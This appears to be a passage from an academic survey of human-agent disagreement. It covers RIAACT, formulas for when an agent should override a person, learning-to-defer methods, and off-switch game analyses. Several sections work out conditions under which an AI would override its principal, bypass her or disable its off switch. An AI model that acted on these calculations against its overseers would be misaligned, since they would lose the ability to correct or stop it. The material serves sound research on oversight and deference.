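Such a policy is also hard to act on because a real discussion has no visible phases. *Planning and execution with phase transitions* proposes treating the current phase as hidden and calculating the probability of each phase from what the agent can observe. Suppose a discussion has four phases averaging 2.25 seconds each and is still going after 5.2 seconds. There is then a 26 per cent chance that it is in its last phase and a 12 per cent chance that it is still in its first. RIAACT estimates these probabilities by simulating the chain many times.

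### Results with a simulated commander

Schurr and colleagues tested RIAACT in DEFACTO with six fire engines. A computer program played the commander, in place of the volunteers in their earlier trials, so they could repeat each setting 50 times. They compared RIAACT with two fixed policies. Under Always Accept, the team carried out every disputed decision immediately, and under Always Reject, it rejected every one.

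The 2008 experiments used only $P(IU)=0.5$, so half of the detected inconsistencies were worth raising. RIAACT saved more buildings than either fixed policy, but its advantage shrank as discussions became longer. The difference was smallest with Normal(12,2), where it was still statistically significant ($p = 0.016$).

That last result is hard to reconcile with the 2008 model. Such a discussion ends within 8.7 seconds only 5 per cent of the time, so agents that can't interrupt it should give way immediately. RIAACT would then have behaved exactly like Always Accept. Perhaps late decisions still saved some buildings in the simulator, although they are worth nothing in the model. The difference could also be due to chance.

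The 2009 experiments set $P(IU)$ to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, again with 50 runs per setting. The ability to interrupt saved 3.2 more buildings, close to the hand-calculated difference of 3.3 (8.1 minus 4.8). But with $P(IU)=0.3$ and Normal(9,5), RIAACT did worse than Always Accept.

We can see why this setting is difficult by adding $P(IU)$ to the earlier formula:

$$EU(\tau)=7.5+2.5\,P(IU)\,F(\tau)$$

With a stopping time of 5.2 seconds, discussion saves 0.39 more buildings on average when $P(IU)$ is 0.7, 0.28 more when it is 0.5 and 0.17 more when it is 0.3. Small losses from the delay could cancel these gains. For example, if a five-second delay let the fire destroy an extra quarter of a building on average, discussion would still be worthwhile at 0.5 but not at 0.3.

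RIAACT's rewards don't include a cost of waiting. A decision carried out with eight seconds left earns as much as one carried out with half a second left. This suits catching a train that leaves at a fixed time better than fighting a fire, which does damage throughout. A time-dependent MDP can have rewards that fall gradually, so a designer could add this cost without changing the method. Scerri and colleagues' 2002 model already included one, $W(t)$.

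The planner's loss to Always Accept also suggests that something in its model was wrong. The planner can choose to give way at once, so with accurate rewards and probabilities it can't do worse on average than a policy that always gives way. Either its model differed from the simulator in a way that mattered, or 50 runs were too few to measure such a small difference.

### Is agreement worth 2.5 buildings?

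The benefit of discussion in RIAACT comes from the difference between 10 and 7.5. The researchers chose these numbers and did not measure how much discussion between people and agents improved decisions. If agreement were worth only half a building, the hand calculation would give a gain of 0.11 buildings with Normal(9,5), even if every completed discussion led to a better decision.

The reward of 10 is still harder to defend because it also covers decisions the agents have too little information to question. Suppose the engines lose all their data about the streets. They can no longer object to anything, so $P(c,H)$ rises from 0.5 to 1. If the rewards stay the same, the modelled value of the commander's decisions rises from 8.75 to 10, although she makes the same decisions as before. Schurr and colleagues allow for finer states, with which a designer could value decisions the agents have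 checked more highly than decisions they couldn't check.

RIAACT also assumes that every discussion would end in agreement given enough time, but some never do. Ana, for example, may trust the radio more than the closure notice and have nothing further to say about it. If 40 per cent of disputes could never end in agreement, the chance of settling one within 5.2 seconds would fall from 22 to 13 per cent, and the expected result would fall from 8.1 buildings to 7.8.

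A discussion can also make a decision worse, because the agents may talk the commander out of a correct order. $P(IU)$ covers only the discussions that improve the decision, and all others are treated as leaving its value unchanged. Suppose half of completed discussions gain 2.5 buildings, but a fifth lose 5 because the agents wrongly persuaded her. The average gain per completed discussion is then 0.25 buildings, compared with 1.25 if the harmful discussions are ignored. If only 30 per cent are useful and a fifth still do harm, the average is a loss of 0.25, and the agents should not argue however much time they have.

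$P(IU)$ therefore depends on the people as well as on the detector. If 53 per cent of the agents' objections are correct, and the commander accepts 80 per cent of the correct ones, $P(IU)$ is 0.42. It may also change during a mission, because a commander who has just heard three false alarms will probably pay less attention to the next objection. The simulated commander had a fixed $P(IU)$, so the experiments couldn't measure how quickly a real one would stop listening.

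### When long discussions are the hard ones

If the length of a discussion in seconds follows Normal(9,5), the discussion becomes more likely to end the longer it has gone on. The chance that it ends within the next second is about 2 per cent at the start and 8 per cent after five seconds. This is realistic if the discussion consists of a fixed set of steps, such as reading a message, looking at a map and confirming a choice.

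Many disagreements probably follow the opposite pattern. Suppose half are misunderstandings that take an average of two seconds to clear up, and half are serious disagreements that take an average of a minute, with both durations exponentially distributed. At the start, the chance of agreement within the next second is 20 per cent. If the two sides are still talking after five seconds, that chance has fallen to 5 per cent, because the disagreement is now 92 per cent likely to be serious.

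The best policy would then be for the agents to raise almost every objection that has a reasonable chance of being correct, but stop after a few seconds if the commander isn't persuaded. Under RIAACT's assumption, the same few seconds of disagreement would be a reason to continue. A designer would have to record how long real disagreements last to find out which pattern applies. CPH could handle either pattern, because designers can also combine phases to produce many short discussions and a few very long ones.

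The absolute times are also uncertain, partly because the text of the 2009 paper uses inconsistent units. The ratio of discussion length to available time is easier to interpret. A discussion that averages nine seconds, with 8.7 seconds available, is about as long as the deadline allows. The same calculation applies if both times are in minutes, provided that carrying out the order also takes proportionally longer. If it still takes half a second, the agents can argue until much closer to the deadline.

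### Discussions that compete for one person

A commander usually has more than one decision to discuss. RIAACT models each team decision separately, and the agents treat each model's policy as a team plan. When an agent learns that a discussion has succeeded or become impossible, it tells the others. This coordination avoids the need to solve one very large planning problem for the whole team. But the separate models don't account for the possibility that two discussions may need the same person's attention.

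If a discussion takes nine seconds and a second objection has to wait for the first to finish, the second will take about 18 seconds, including the wait. With 8.7 seconds left, there is almost no point in raising it. Two agents that planned separately could each expect to gain half a building, even though the second objection gained nothing and perhaps distracted the commander from the first. Software that managed all the objections together could raise the most valuable one and let the commander's other decisions stand.

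Response times also depend heavily on workload, as they did for the supervisors in Hardin and Goodrich's simulated searches. A planner that measured response times only in a quiet period would badly underestimate how long a busy commander takes to answer. It could instead use separate response-time distributions for a busy and an idle commander, much as other models use separate error rates for an attentive and an inattentive person.

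Agents built on language models face longer and less predictable delays. An agent working overnight on a computer may find a problem with the user's instructions at 2 a.m., when she won't answer until morning. Its deadline is when it has to take a step that is hard to undo. Longer discussions may also be less likely to improve the decision, since the agents in Wu and colleagues' tests did worse with customers who demanded detailed explanations. In that case, RIAACT's calculation would overestimate the value of continuing the discussion.

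Agents can often keep working while they argue, although RIAACT's resolve action takes place before the team carries anything out. If the tunnel and the bridge are both to the north, the car can drive north while Ana and the software talk, and the discussion causes no delay until the roads divide. Similarly, the overnight agent can send its objection at once and leave the disputed step until last. A designer can therefore gain time for discussion by scheduling the disputed step late, much as Electric Elves gained time by postponing meetings.

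### Running out of time means giving way

In RIAACT, if the commander has control but hasn't decided when only three seconds remain, the agents take the decision back and make it themselves. If she has decided and they can't persuade her otherwise, they carry out her choice, even if it is wrong.

This follows partly from the rewards, which are 7.5 buildings for a human decision that the agents dispute and 5 for an agent decision that the human disputes. As long as those averages are right, replacing the human's choice with the agents' would lower the expected result. But like the 2002 model, RIAACT ignores how bad a particular order is, so it values an order at 7.5 buildings even if the agents predict that it will save only two.

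Finer states could correct that value, but the agents still couldn't override her. In the state $H_{di}$, they can only execute her decision or try to resolve the disagreement, even if they are almost certain that her decision will save nothing. When time runs out, they carry it out despite having objected.

Always Reject was the only policy in the experiments that rejected the commander's disputed decisions, and it rejected all of them, including the half that were right when $P(IU)$ was 0.5. The researchers didn't test a policy that discussed the decision first and overrode her only if the predicted loss was still large when time ran out.

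## When to overrule a person who shares the agent's goal

Suppose RIAACT's agents could override the commander as well as argue with her. This is simplest to analyse when both sides share a goal and disagree only about the facts or the means. For example, Ana and the car share the goal of getting her to her flight on time but disagree about which route will do that.

### The expected gain from an override

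Let $a_H$ be the person's choice, $a_A$ the agent's choice, and $U$ the value of the outcome, which both sides measure in the same way. $I$ stands for everything else the agent knows. If the agent defers, the expected result is $\mathbb{E}[U(a_H)\mid I,a_H]$. If it overrides, the expected result is $\mathbb{E}[U(a_A)\mid I,a_H]-C$, where $C$ is the cost of overriding. The agent should therefore override only if

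$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[U(a_A)-U(a_H)\mid I,a_H\bigr] > C$$

The cost $C$ covers any harm the override itself does. Ana might grab the wheel in response, or switch off the automation and lose its help on later trips. If she hates losing control of her own car, that counts too.

The agent's information includes the person's choice because that choice is evidence. If the software gave the bridge a 90 per cent chance of being the better route and Ana, who is usually right about routes, orders the tunnel, the software should lower that estimate. RIAACT's agents would override people too often if they relied only on their own local predictions.

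When there is time to talk, an override also has to do better than an objection, which might get the same result while leaving the decision to the person. Objections have drawbacks too. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) weighs the benefit of advice against the burden of reconciling it with the person's own judgement. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) splits the effect of giving someone an AI's information into the most they could gain from it and a penalty for using it badly. This penalty can exceed the gain, and then the person would have decided better alone.

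### Who is right when they disagree

Suppose there are two routes, each equally likely to be the better one. The software picks the better route 90 per cent of the time and Ana picks it 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 mornings, we would expect:

| | Ana right | Ana wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software right | 72 | 18 |
| Software wrong | 8 | 2 |

They disagree on 26 mornings, and the software is right on 18 of those, or 69 per cent. In general, if the agent is right with probability $p$ and the person with probability $q$,

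$$P(\text{agent right}\mid\text{disagreement})=\frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q)+q(1-p)}$$

Suppose the agent is right 75 per cent of the time, the person is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. When exactly one of them is right, it is the agent in 15 out of 35 cases, or 43 per cent. If nothing else distinguishes the cases, the agent is more likely to be right than the person whenever its accuracy, $p$, is greater than the person's, $q$.

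An agent deciding whether to overrule a person should weigh the harm of overriding as well as its chance of being right. Suppose the wrong route takes 30 minutes longer. Over the 26 disagreements, the better software would save 30 minutes 18 times by overriding and lose 30 minutes eight times, an average saving of about 11.5 minutes per disagreement. If a struggle over the wheel would be worse than losing 11.5 minutes, the car should defer, even though it is probably right.

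Overriding Ana every time would also limit the team to the software's own accuracy of 90 per cent. To do better, the software has to identify the disagreements in which she is right. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) proves a general version of this, under an assumption about cases where the two agree. If the algorithm is more accurate than the person, the team outperforms both only if the algorithm is more likely wrong than right in the cases where the team follows the person against it.

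Real disagreements seem fairly similar to the invented ones. Across the ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), people and AI disagreed in an average of about 33 per cent of cases. The AI was right in roughly 64 per cent of those disagreements, or 21 per cent of all cases. People who saw the AI correctly disagree with them adopted its judgement only 34 per cent of the time. Decisions were more accurate when a second person, deciding independently, broke the tie than when the first person was given advice. A team with a second person available may therefore be able to correct many errors without letting the software override anyone.

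Ana's reaction to an objection is also evidence about who is right. Suppose she changes her mind 60 per cent of the time when she is wrong and 10 per cent of the time when she is right. She then insists on 7.2 of the 18 mornings when she was wrong and 7.2 of the eight when she was right. When she insists, the software's chance of being right falls from 69 to 50 per cent, so it no longer has any reason to override her. If she changes her mind only 34 per cent of the time when wrong, her insistence is weaker evidence, and the software's chance of being right is 62 per cent.

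### Shared errors and private information

The errors of people and software are often correlated, because both may rely on the same traffic feed. Suppose Ana and the better software are both wrong on eight mornings in 100 instead of two, while their individual accuracies stay the same. They then disagree on 14 mornings, and the software is right on 12 of them, or 86 per cent. Correlation has the opposite effect for the weaker software. If Ana and the weaker software are both wrong on 15 mornings instead of five, the software is right in only a third of their disagreements.

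Correlation therefore strengthens the case for following whichever party is more accurate, but it doesn't change the total number of errors that overriding can remove, which is still ten mornings in 100 for the better software. *Beyond AI advice* found some correlation of this kind. When the AI was wrong, people's independent choices resembled the AI's.

Ana may also have information that the software lacks. Suppose that on a quarter of mornings she has heard a radio report, and is right 98 per cent of the time. On the other mornings she is right 74 per cent of the time, so her average is still 80 per cent. When they disagree, the better software is right 76 per cent of the time if she hasn't heard a report, but only 16 per cent if she has. If it checks whether she has heard a report, and follows her whenever she has, the team is right 92 per cent of the time, more often than either of them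 alone.

When the agent and the person each have only part of the information needed, even a perfect rule for choosing between their answers can make mistakes, because sometimes both answers are wrong. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) demonstrates this with an artificial task in which the machine sees one feature, the person sees another, and the correct label depends on both. In such cases the two need to share what they know, and an override would discard the person's information.

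### Unequal harms, reversibility and overconfidence

So far both kinds of mistake have cost the same. Let $L_H$ be the loss from carrying out a wrong order, and $L_A$ the loss from replacing a right one. If $P$ is the chance that the agent is right, given the disagreement, it should override when

$$P>\frac{L_A+C}{L_H+L_A}$$

If following a wrong order would waste 40 minutes, replacing a right one would waste 10, and $C$ is zero, the threshold is 20 per cent. The weaker software should then override Ana, even though it has only a 43 per cent chance of being right. If the two losses are swapped, the threshold is 80 per cent, and even the better software should defer. If stopping is safe, declining may be better than overriding, because the person can still carry out the order herself.

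Reversibility matters because it reduces one of these losses. Suppose the car will see at the tunnel entrance whether the tunnel is open, and turning back from there would add four minutes, while wrongly taking the bridge would add 30. The car should then override Ana only if the chance that she is wrong exceeds 30/34, or 88 per cent. At 69 per cent, it should take the tunnel, because her mistake would be much easier to undo than its own. If the car could instead turn back from the bridge with a loss of four minutes, but couldn't turn back from the tunnel, the threshold would fall to 12 per cent.

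These calculations need an accurate value of $p$. If the software's estimated accuracy is 90 per cent but its true accuracy is only 75 per cent, it will calculate a 69 per cent chance of being right in a disagreement when the true figure is 43 per cent. Overriding Ana whenever they disagree would then lower the team's accuracy from 80 to 75 per cent. An agent that overrides only when it predicts a large gain is also prone to acting on overestimates, because an unusually large predicted gain is more likely than others to be too high.

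Comparing an agent's stated confidence with its actual results can correct part of the error in that confidence. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (2021) tested an image classifier on pictures with four levels of added noise. The gap between its confidence and its accuracy averaged 7 to 12 percentage points. Adjusting the confidence with only ten labelled examples reduced the gap to between 5 and 7 points, and using 5,000 examples hardly reduced it further. So calibrating an agent may take little data, but a gap of several points could remain, and it matters most when the expected benefits and drawbacks of overruling the person are nearly equal.

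### Learning to defer

A designer can also use past cases to learn which decisions the agent should make and which the person should make. The older approach, rejection learning, lets a model decline a case for a fixed penalty, so it declines whenever it is unsure. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, pointed out that this approach ignores how well the person will handle the case. If a model is poor at detecting non-pigmented melanoma but the doctor is even worse, the model should make the diagnosis despite its uncertainty.

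Their method, learning to defer, trains the model on the errors of the whole team. Written as a loss to minimize, it is

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_i\Bigl[(1-s_i)\,\ell(y_i,m_i)+s_i\bigl(\ell(y_i,d_i)+\gamma\bigr)\Bigr]$$

For case $i$, $y_i$ is the right answer, $m_i$ is the model's answer and $d_i$ is the person's. The function $\ell$ measures how bad an answer is. The variable $s_i$ is 1 if the model passes and 0 if it decides, and $\gamma$ is an optional penalty for passing. If the person's loss is the same on every case, the method reduces to rejection learning.

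Madras and colleagues tested learning to defer with simulated decision-makers on two sets of real records, one of criminal defendants and one of patients. In one test, they gave the decision-maker extra information but reversed 30 per cent of its answers for one group, such as younger defendants, which left it less accurate overall than the model. Using both still gave the best results, and the model learned to pass more often on the group where the decision-maker was reliable. At every rate of passing, learning to defer was more accurate than rejection learning.

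Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the rule that minimizes the team's errors. For a case with features $x$, the model should defer if

$$\max_y P(Y=y\mid x)\le P(M=Y\mid x)$$

where $Y$ is the right answer and $M$ is the expert's. In words, it should defer if its best answer is no more likely to be right than the expert's answer. Training a model to follow this rule directly is hard, because the number of errors changes in jumps as the model's parameters change. Mozannar and Sontag therefore treat deferral, written $\perp$, as one more possible answer and use a smooth loss:

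$$L=-\log \pi_y(x)-\mathbb{1}[m=y]\log \pi_\perp(x)$$

Here $\pi_y$ and $\pi_\perp$ are the probabilities the model assigns to the right answer and to deferral, and the second term applies only to cases the expert got right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, minimizing this loss produces the optimal rule. For example, if the model's best answer is right with probability 0.7 and the expert is right with probability 0.8, the ideal outputs are 0.7/1.8 = 0.39 for the answer and 0.8/1.8 = 0.44 for deferral, so the model defers.

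In one experiment, a simulated expert knew five of ten categories of photograph and guessed at the rest. With 2,000 training images, the new method was right 70 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for a method that estimated the model's and the expert's confidence separately and then compared them. Another experiment used real people's labels to simulate an average human annotator, who was right 95.2 per cent of the time. The annotator and model together were right 96.3 per cent of the time, and the model decided about half of the images itself, with 99.2 per cent accuracy. The method that compared separate confidences was right 95.1 per cent of the time, no better than the annotator alone.

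In learning to defer, unlike in overriding, the model decides who will answer before the person has answered, so it can't use her choice as evidence. If Ana's radio report isn't among the features in $x$, the model can't take it into account. But learning to defer avoids the friction of an override, because the person never makes a decision for the software to reverse.

Recent work relaxes some of these limits. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) lets the system correct an expert's answer after receiving it, which comes much closer to the criterion for overriding. A mistake in learning how to correct answers then also affects which experts the system consults later. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) objects that the standard method needs many expert-labelled cases and depends on the particular experts it learned from. Its alternative avoids this training and judges when the model is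 too uncertain to decide by using conformal prediction, which gives a set of plausible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) allows for an expert whose accuracy changes over time, for example by falling as she tires during the morning and recovering after lunch.

### Autonomy that widens with human approval

*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that learns from people's reactions how much to do alone. It has four levels of autonomy. At the lowest, a person performs the action herself. At the second, she approves the action in advance, at the third she watches and can intervene, and at the highest she isn't involved. The system learns how likely she is to approve, disapprove or intervene in each situation, then plans to reach its goal with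 the lowest total penalty, including a penalty for using her help.

A set of constraints, the autonomy profile, limits which levels the system may use for each action. To try a level outside the profile, it must first get a person's permission. In a simulated delivery task, a robot had to cross roads and open doors on a campus. It could see the doors' colours, but their meaning differed between buildings, so it had to learn from feedback which doors it could open alone. When it repeated one delivery route, its share of actions at each level changed as follows:

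| Level of autonomy | Run 0 | Run 25 | Run 100 | Run 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 12.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% | 12.5% |
| Approved first | 45.8% | 12.5% | None | None |
| Supervised | None | 50.0% | None | None |
| Unsupervised | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |

By run 150, after about 275 pieces of feedback, the robot was using the least burdensome suitable level in almost every situation it could reach. With random deliveries across the campus, it needed about 375 pieces of feedback and 450 runs to do nearly as well everywhere.

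The system cannot detect that the person is wrong, and Basich and colleagues state that the human always has authority. Their measure of competence depends on her feedback. If she wrongly believes that the robot can't open red doors, it will keep asking for help with them, and if she approves too readily, it will gain too much autonomy. They also assume that her responses eventually stabilize. They expect this to happen once she has seen enough of the robot's performance, provided that its abilities don't change. Regular software updates would break that condition.

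More recent proposals for AI agents also separate what an agent can do from what it may do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that designers can give a capable agent little autonomy, and a weaker agent more autonomy on simple tasks. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) sets autonomy separately for each skill. Raising it requires evidence of competence and a recorded human authorization, while a drop in quality lowers it automatically. This asymmetry guards against an overconfident agent, but none of these designs lets an agent earn the right to overrule people through a good record.

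### Classifiers for blind spots

*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) trained a model to predict where an agent would make serious mistakes because its simulator left something out. *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) allowed for human blind spots too. In its driving example, the agent learns in a simulator without ambulances and the person demonstrates driving on roads without large trucks, but real roads have both.

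The method first imitates the person's demonstrations to find features that she uses and the agent ignores, such as the presence of an ambulance. It then labels a situation in the simulator, where the researchers assume the agent is optimal, as a human blind spot if the person's predicted action scores much worse than the agent's. In the demonstrations, it labels a mismatch between the person's action and the agent's as an agent blind spot if one of the ignored features is present, and as a random human error otherwise.

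These labels don't show how common each kind of blind spot is in the real world, because the simulator and the demonstrations each cover only part of it. The researchers estimate the real proportions by assuming that the person and the agent never share a blind spot. Suppose 20 per cent of simulated situations are human blind spots and 50 per cent of demonstrated situations are agent blind spots. Then about 11 per cent of real situations are human blind spots, 44 per cent are agent blind spots, and both parties can handle the other 44 per cent. Two classifiers trained on data in these proportions predict the chance of each kind of blind spot, and the party less likely to have one acts.

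In the driving simulation and in a game of catching fruit, this rule earned much more reward than the agent or the simulated human alone, and nearly as much as a rule trained directly in the full environment. Selecting features was essential. When the researchers skipped this step, the system treated red trees as a sign of danger and always gave the human control, because the trees were green in the simulator and red elsewhere.

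The assumption about shared blind spots is a serious weakness, since the rule always picks either the agent or the person, even when neither is safe. If a truck and an ambulance appear together, it may hand control to someone who can't deal with the truck. If the simulator's rewards are wrong, the method will also record correct human decisions as errors. *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020), a journal paper from the same group, continued the work on agents trained in simulation.

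*When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) tests a related idea, which is to ask for human input wherever a model predicts the most disagreement between the person and the AI. This rule did consistently worse than rules that were also based on how much each judgement helped to predict the outcome. For example, Ana and the car may disagree strongly about the colour of the bridge, but settling that wouldn't help them choose a route.

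### When people respond to the rule

All three methods learn from how people behaved before the rule was in force, or assume that their behaviour will settle, but people may decide differently once they know that software can overrule them. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) studied this in men's professional tennis. From 2006, players could challenge an official's line call, and the Hawk-Eye camera system would publicly overturn it if it was wrong. Hawk-Eye had recorded where balls landed at some earlier tournaments, so the researchers could compare officials' initial calls in 109 matches where challenges were not allowed and 589 where they were.

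When players could challenge calls, officials called more close balls in. For balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25 per cent. For balls up to 20 mm inside, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 percentage points. A likely reason is that the two mistakes had different consequences. Reversing an "in" call usually settles the point, but a wrong "out" call has already stopped play, so the umpire must make another ruling that players can dispute. After a reversal, officials became less likely to repeat that mistake on close calls later in the same match.

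Officials didn't seem to take less care because Hawk-Eye would catch their errors. Their error rate within 100 mm of the line was 1.1 percentage points lower with challenges, though that could be chance. Tournaments weren't randomly assigned to have challenges, and when Almog and colleagues compared only events they observed both with and without them, the shift near the line was smaller and no longer statistically significant. The changes within matches make it more plausible that officials were responding to the reversals.

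The officials' response also changed the value of the technology. If all remaining errors are equally bad and corrections cost nothing, it is worth spending about 32 per cent more on the system given the officials' new behaviour than given their old behaviour. But if a remaining mistaken "in" call is more than about four times as bad as a mistaken "out" call, the system is worth less than their old behaviour would suggest.

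A rule for overriding Ana could fail in the same way. Its designer might assume that she is right 80 per cent of the time, and so have software that is right 90 per cent of the time override her whenever they disagree. If the overrides make her more careful and she is now right 92 per cent of the time, the software is right in only 44 per cent of disagreements and should stop overriding her. If she relaxes and is right only 70 per cent of the time, the software is right in 79 per cent of disagreements, and the case for overriding her is stronger than the designer thought.

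The software may not detect either change, because when it overrides Ana it can't observe what would have happened if it had deferred. The rate of disagreement is a poor substitute, because it would fall from 26 to 16 per cent if Ana improved but would also fall if she began ordering whatever the software would accept.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* suggests that the model could use a description of the expert's current state instead of the time alone. That description could include how often the software had recently overruled her. The software would still need to let some disputed decisions stand, preferably ones where a mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse, so that it could keep measuring how often she was right.

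## When the agent is unsure what the person wants

The rule for overriding Ana compared the two routes only by how well each would get her to her flight. Suppose the car thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that she is going to the airport and a 5 per cent chance that she is visiting her sister, who lives near the tunnel. Both routes are open, and Ana orders the one that suits her purpose 92 per cent of the time. If she orders the tunnel, the chance that she is visiting her sister rises to 38 per cent. If she reconsiders from scratch and orders it again, the chance rises to 87 per cent. Her order is evidence about her goal. If the car overrode her because the tunnel is a poor way to the airport, it would be judging her order by a goal she may not have.

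### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot with this kind of doubt would let a person stop it. The robot is considering an action worth $U$ to the person. She knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act immediately and bypass her, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for her to let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot's only objective is the best result for her, so their interests never conflict.

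A perfectly rational person lets the robot go ahead if $U$ is at least 0 and otherwise switches it off. Waiting is therefore worth $U$ or 0, whichever is larger. In every case this is at least as good as acting and at least as good as switching off, so it must also be at least as good on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]\ \ge\ \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. Suppose it is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2. Acting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 on average. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the person blocks the action whenever it would do harm.

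Asking first is better even for a confident robot, but only slightly. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses Stuart Russell's example of a robot assistant, Rob, that can book Alice an expensive hotel. If Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking is worth 10 on average and asking first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5.

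These results depend on the person's choice being related to $U$. If lightning were as likely to switch the robot off before a good action as before a bad one, waiting would never be better than the better of the other two options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore require the robot to treat the switch as information about what the person wants.

### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose that the person misjudges the action with probability $e$, whether it is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

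$$0.8(1-e)\times 10-0.2\,e\times 10=8-10e$$

Acting is still worth 6, so waiting is better only if $e$ is below 0.2, the chance that the robot is wrong to act. When the possible gain and loss are equal, whoever errs less often should decide, as in the disagreements over Ana's route.

A robot that is certain about $U$ should never wait for someone who might err, since she can only make its decision worse. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also concludes that, with a person of limited rationality, the robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty isn't enough, because the robot in the example is uncertain and still bypasses anyone who errs more than 20 per cent of the time.

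Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also studied a Boltzmann-rational person, whose errors become rarer as the stakes rise. (They define β the other way round, as a measure of noise.) At $\beta=0.1$, she misjudges an action worth ±10 about 27 per cent of the time, so waiting is worth 5.3 and the robot should act. If both stakes double, her error rate falls to 12 per cent. Waiting is then worth 13.6 and acting 12, so the robot should wait. The model therefore favours deferring on important decisions, provided that people really do judge them better. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the gain from waiting is

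$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,P(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that she allows an action worth $U$, and $\pi'$ is how quickly that probability rises with $U$. $C$ is the event that she reverses what the robot would have done. The last term is what the robot would lose if her reversals were unrelated to $U$. The first term is what it gains because they do depend on $U$, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumptions of normal beliefs and Boltzmann errors, and proves that the robot's choice always depends on just five statistics.

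In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Designing the robot to be more uncertain than that made it defer more but achieve less, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. They concede that in their game the person is the robot's only source of information. A robot with another source might disable its off switch, learn what it needed elsewhere and then decide.

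### Misheard answers and agents that avoid information

Deferring to a perfectly rational person can still go wrong if the robot misunderstands her. Neth imagines that Rob hears Alice over a noisy channel and mistakes "yes" for "no", or "no" for "yes", with probability $g$. Asking about the hotel in the −10 to 90 case is then worth $40.5-41g$. Booking without asking is worth 40, so Rob should bypass Alice if $g$ is above about 1.2 per cent. In the −40 to 60 case, where Rob knows less about her wishes, asking is better until $g$ reaches 31 per cent. A robot that is already confident therefore has the least incentive to defer. Asking Alice to repeat herself would help if the errors were random but not if Rob consistently misread what she meant.

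Neth's other objection concerns the principle behind the off-switch result, that free information never makes a decision worse on average. I. J. Good proved this in 1967 for agents that maximize expected utility and are certain to update their beliefs by the rules of probability. Designers might have other reasons to want a cautious agent that gives extra weight to the worst case, but such an agent may refuse information because it could be misleading. Exact updating also takes so much computation that a real agent could at best approximate it, and an agent that knows this can sometimes reasonably decline information.

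These arguments show that an agent isn't guaranteed to ask, but they don't establish how often a real system would avoid asking. Neth also assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI agents follow decision rules of this kind, though nothing in current architectures obviously corresponds to one.

### When each side sees only part of the situation

In the original game the person knows everything that matters. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, gave the person and the AI different information instead. In their main example, a human wants an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code for the job is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values for both of them:

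| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code averages −1, and approve on version 2.0, where it averages +2. This gives an average result of 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75. This is the best possible plan, even though the human is perfectly rational and the assistant's only goal is hers.

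The assistant gains by bypassing her because it can't tell her what it has seen. If it could say "this is modern code", she could approve the two good combinations and refuse the two bad ones, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is among the best plans if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, or if its observations add nothing to hers. If there is time for the agent to object and include its evidence, doing so can therefore remove the reason for an override.

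Giving the human more information, but not all of it, can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant should always ask when the human knows only the first digit of her version number. When she knows the full number, it should run one type of code without asking. If it does ask, she can infer that the code is of the other type, and she now knows enough to use that hint. The average result rises from 1 to 1.33 even though the assistant defers less. Garber and colleagues also construct cases in which letting the assistant send one more kind of message makes it defer less.

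In all these examples, the model's payoffs are correct and the assistant bypasses the human for the human's benefit. The examples show that doubt about a person's preferences isn't enough to make an agent accept oversight, though they don't show that such an agent would harm that person. But an assistant that had learned to run legacy code without asking would still do so if somebody had entered the wrong payoffs, and the human would have no chance to stop it.

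### Should robots be obedient?

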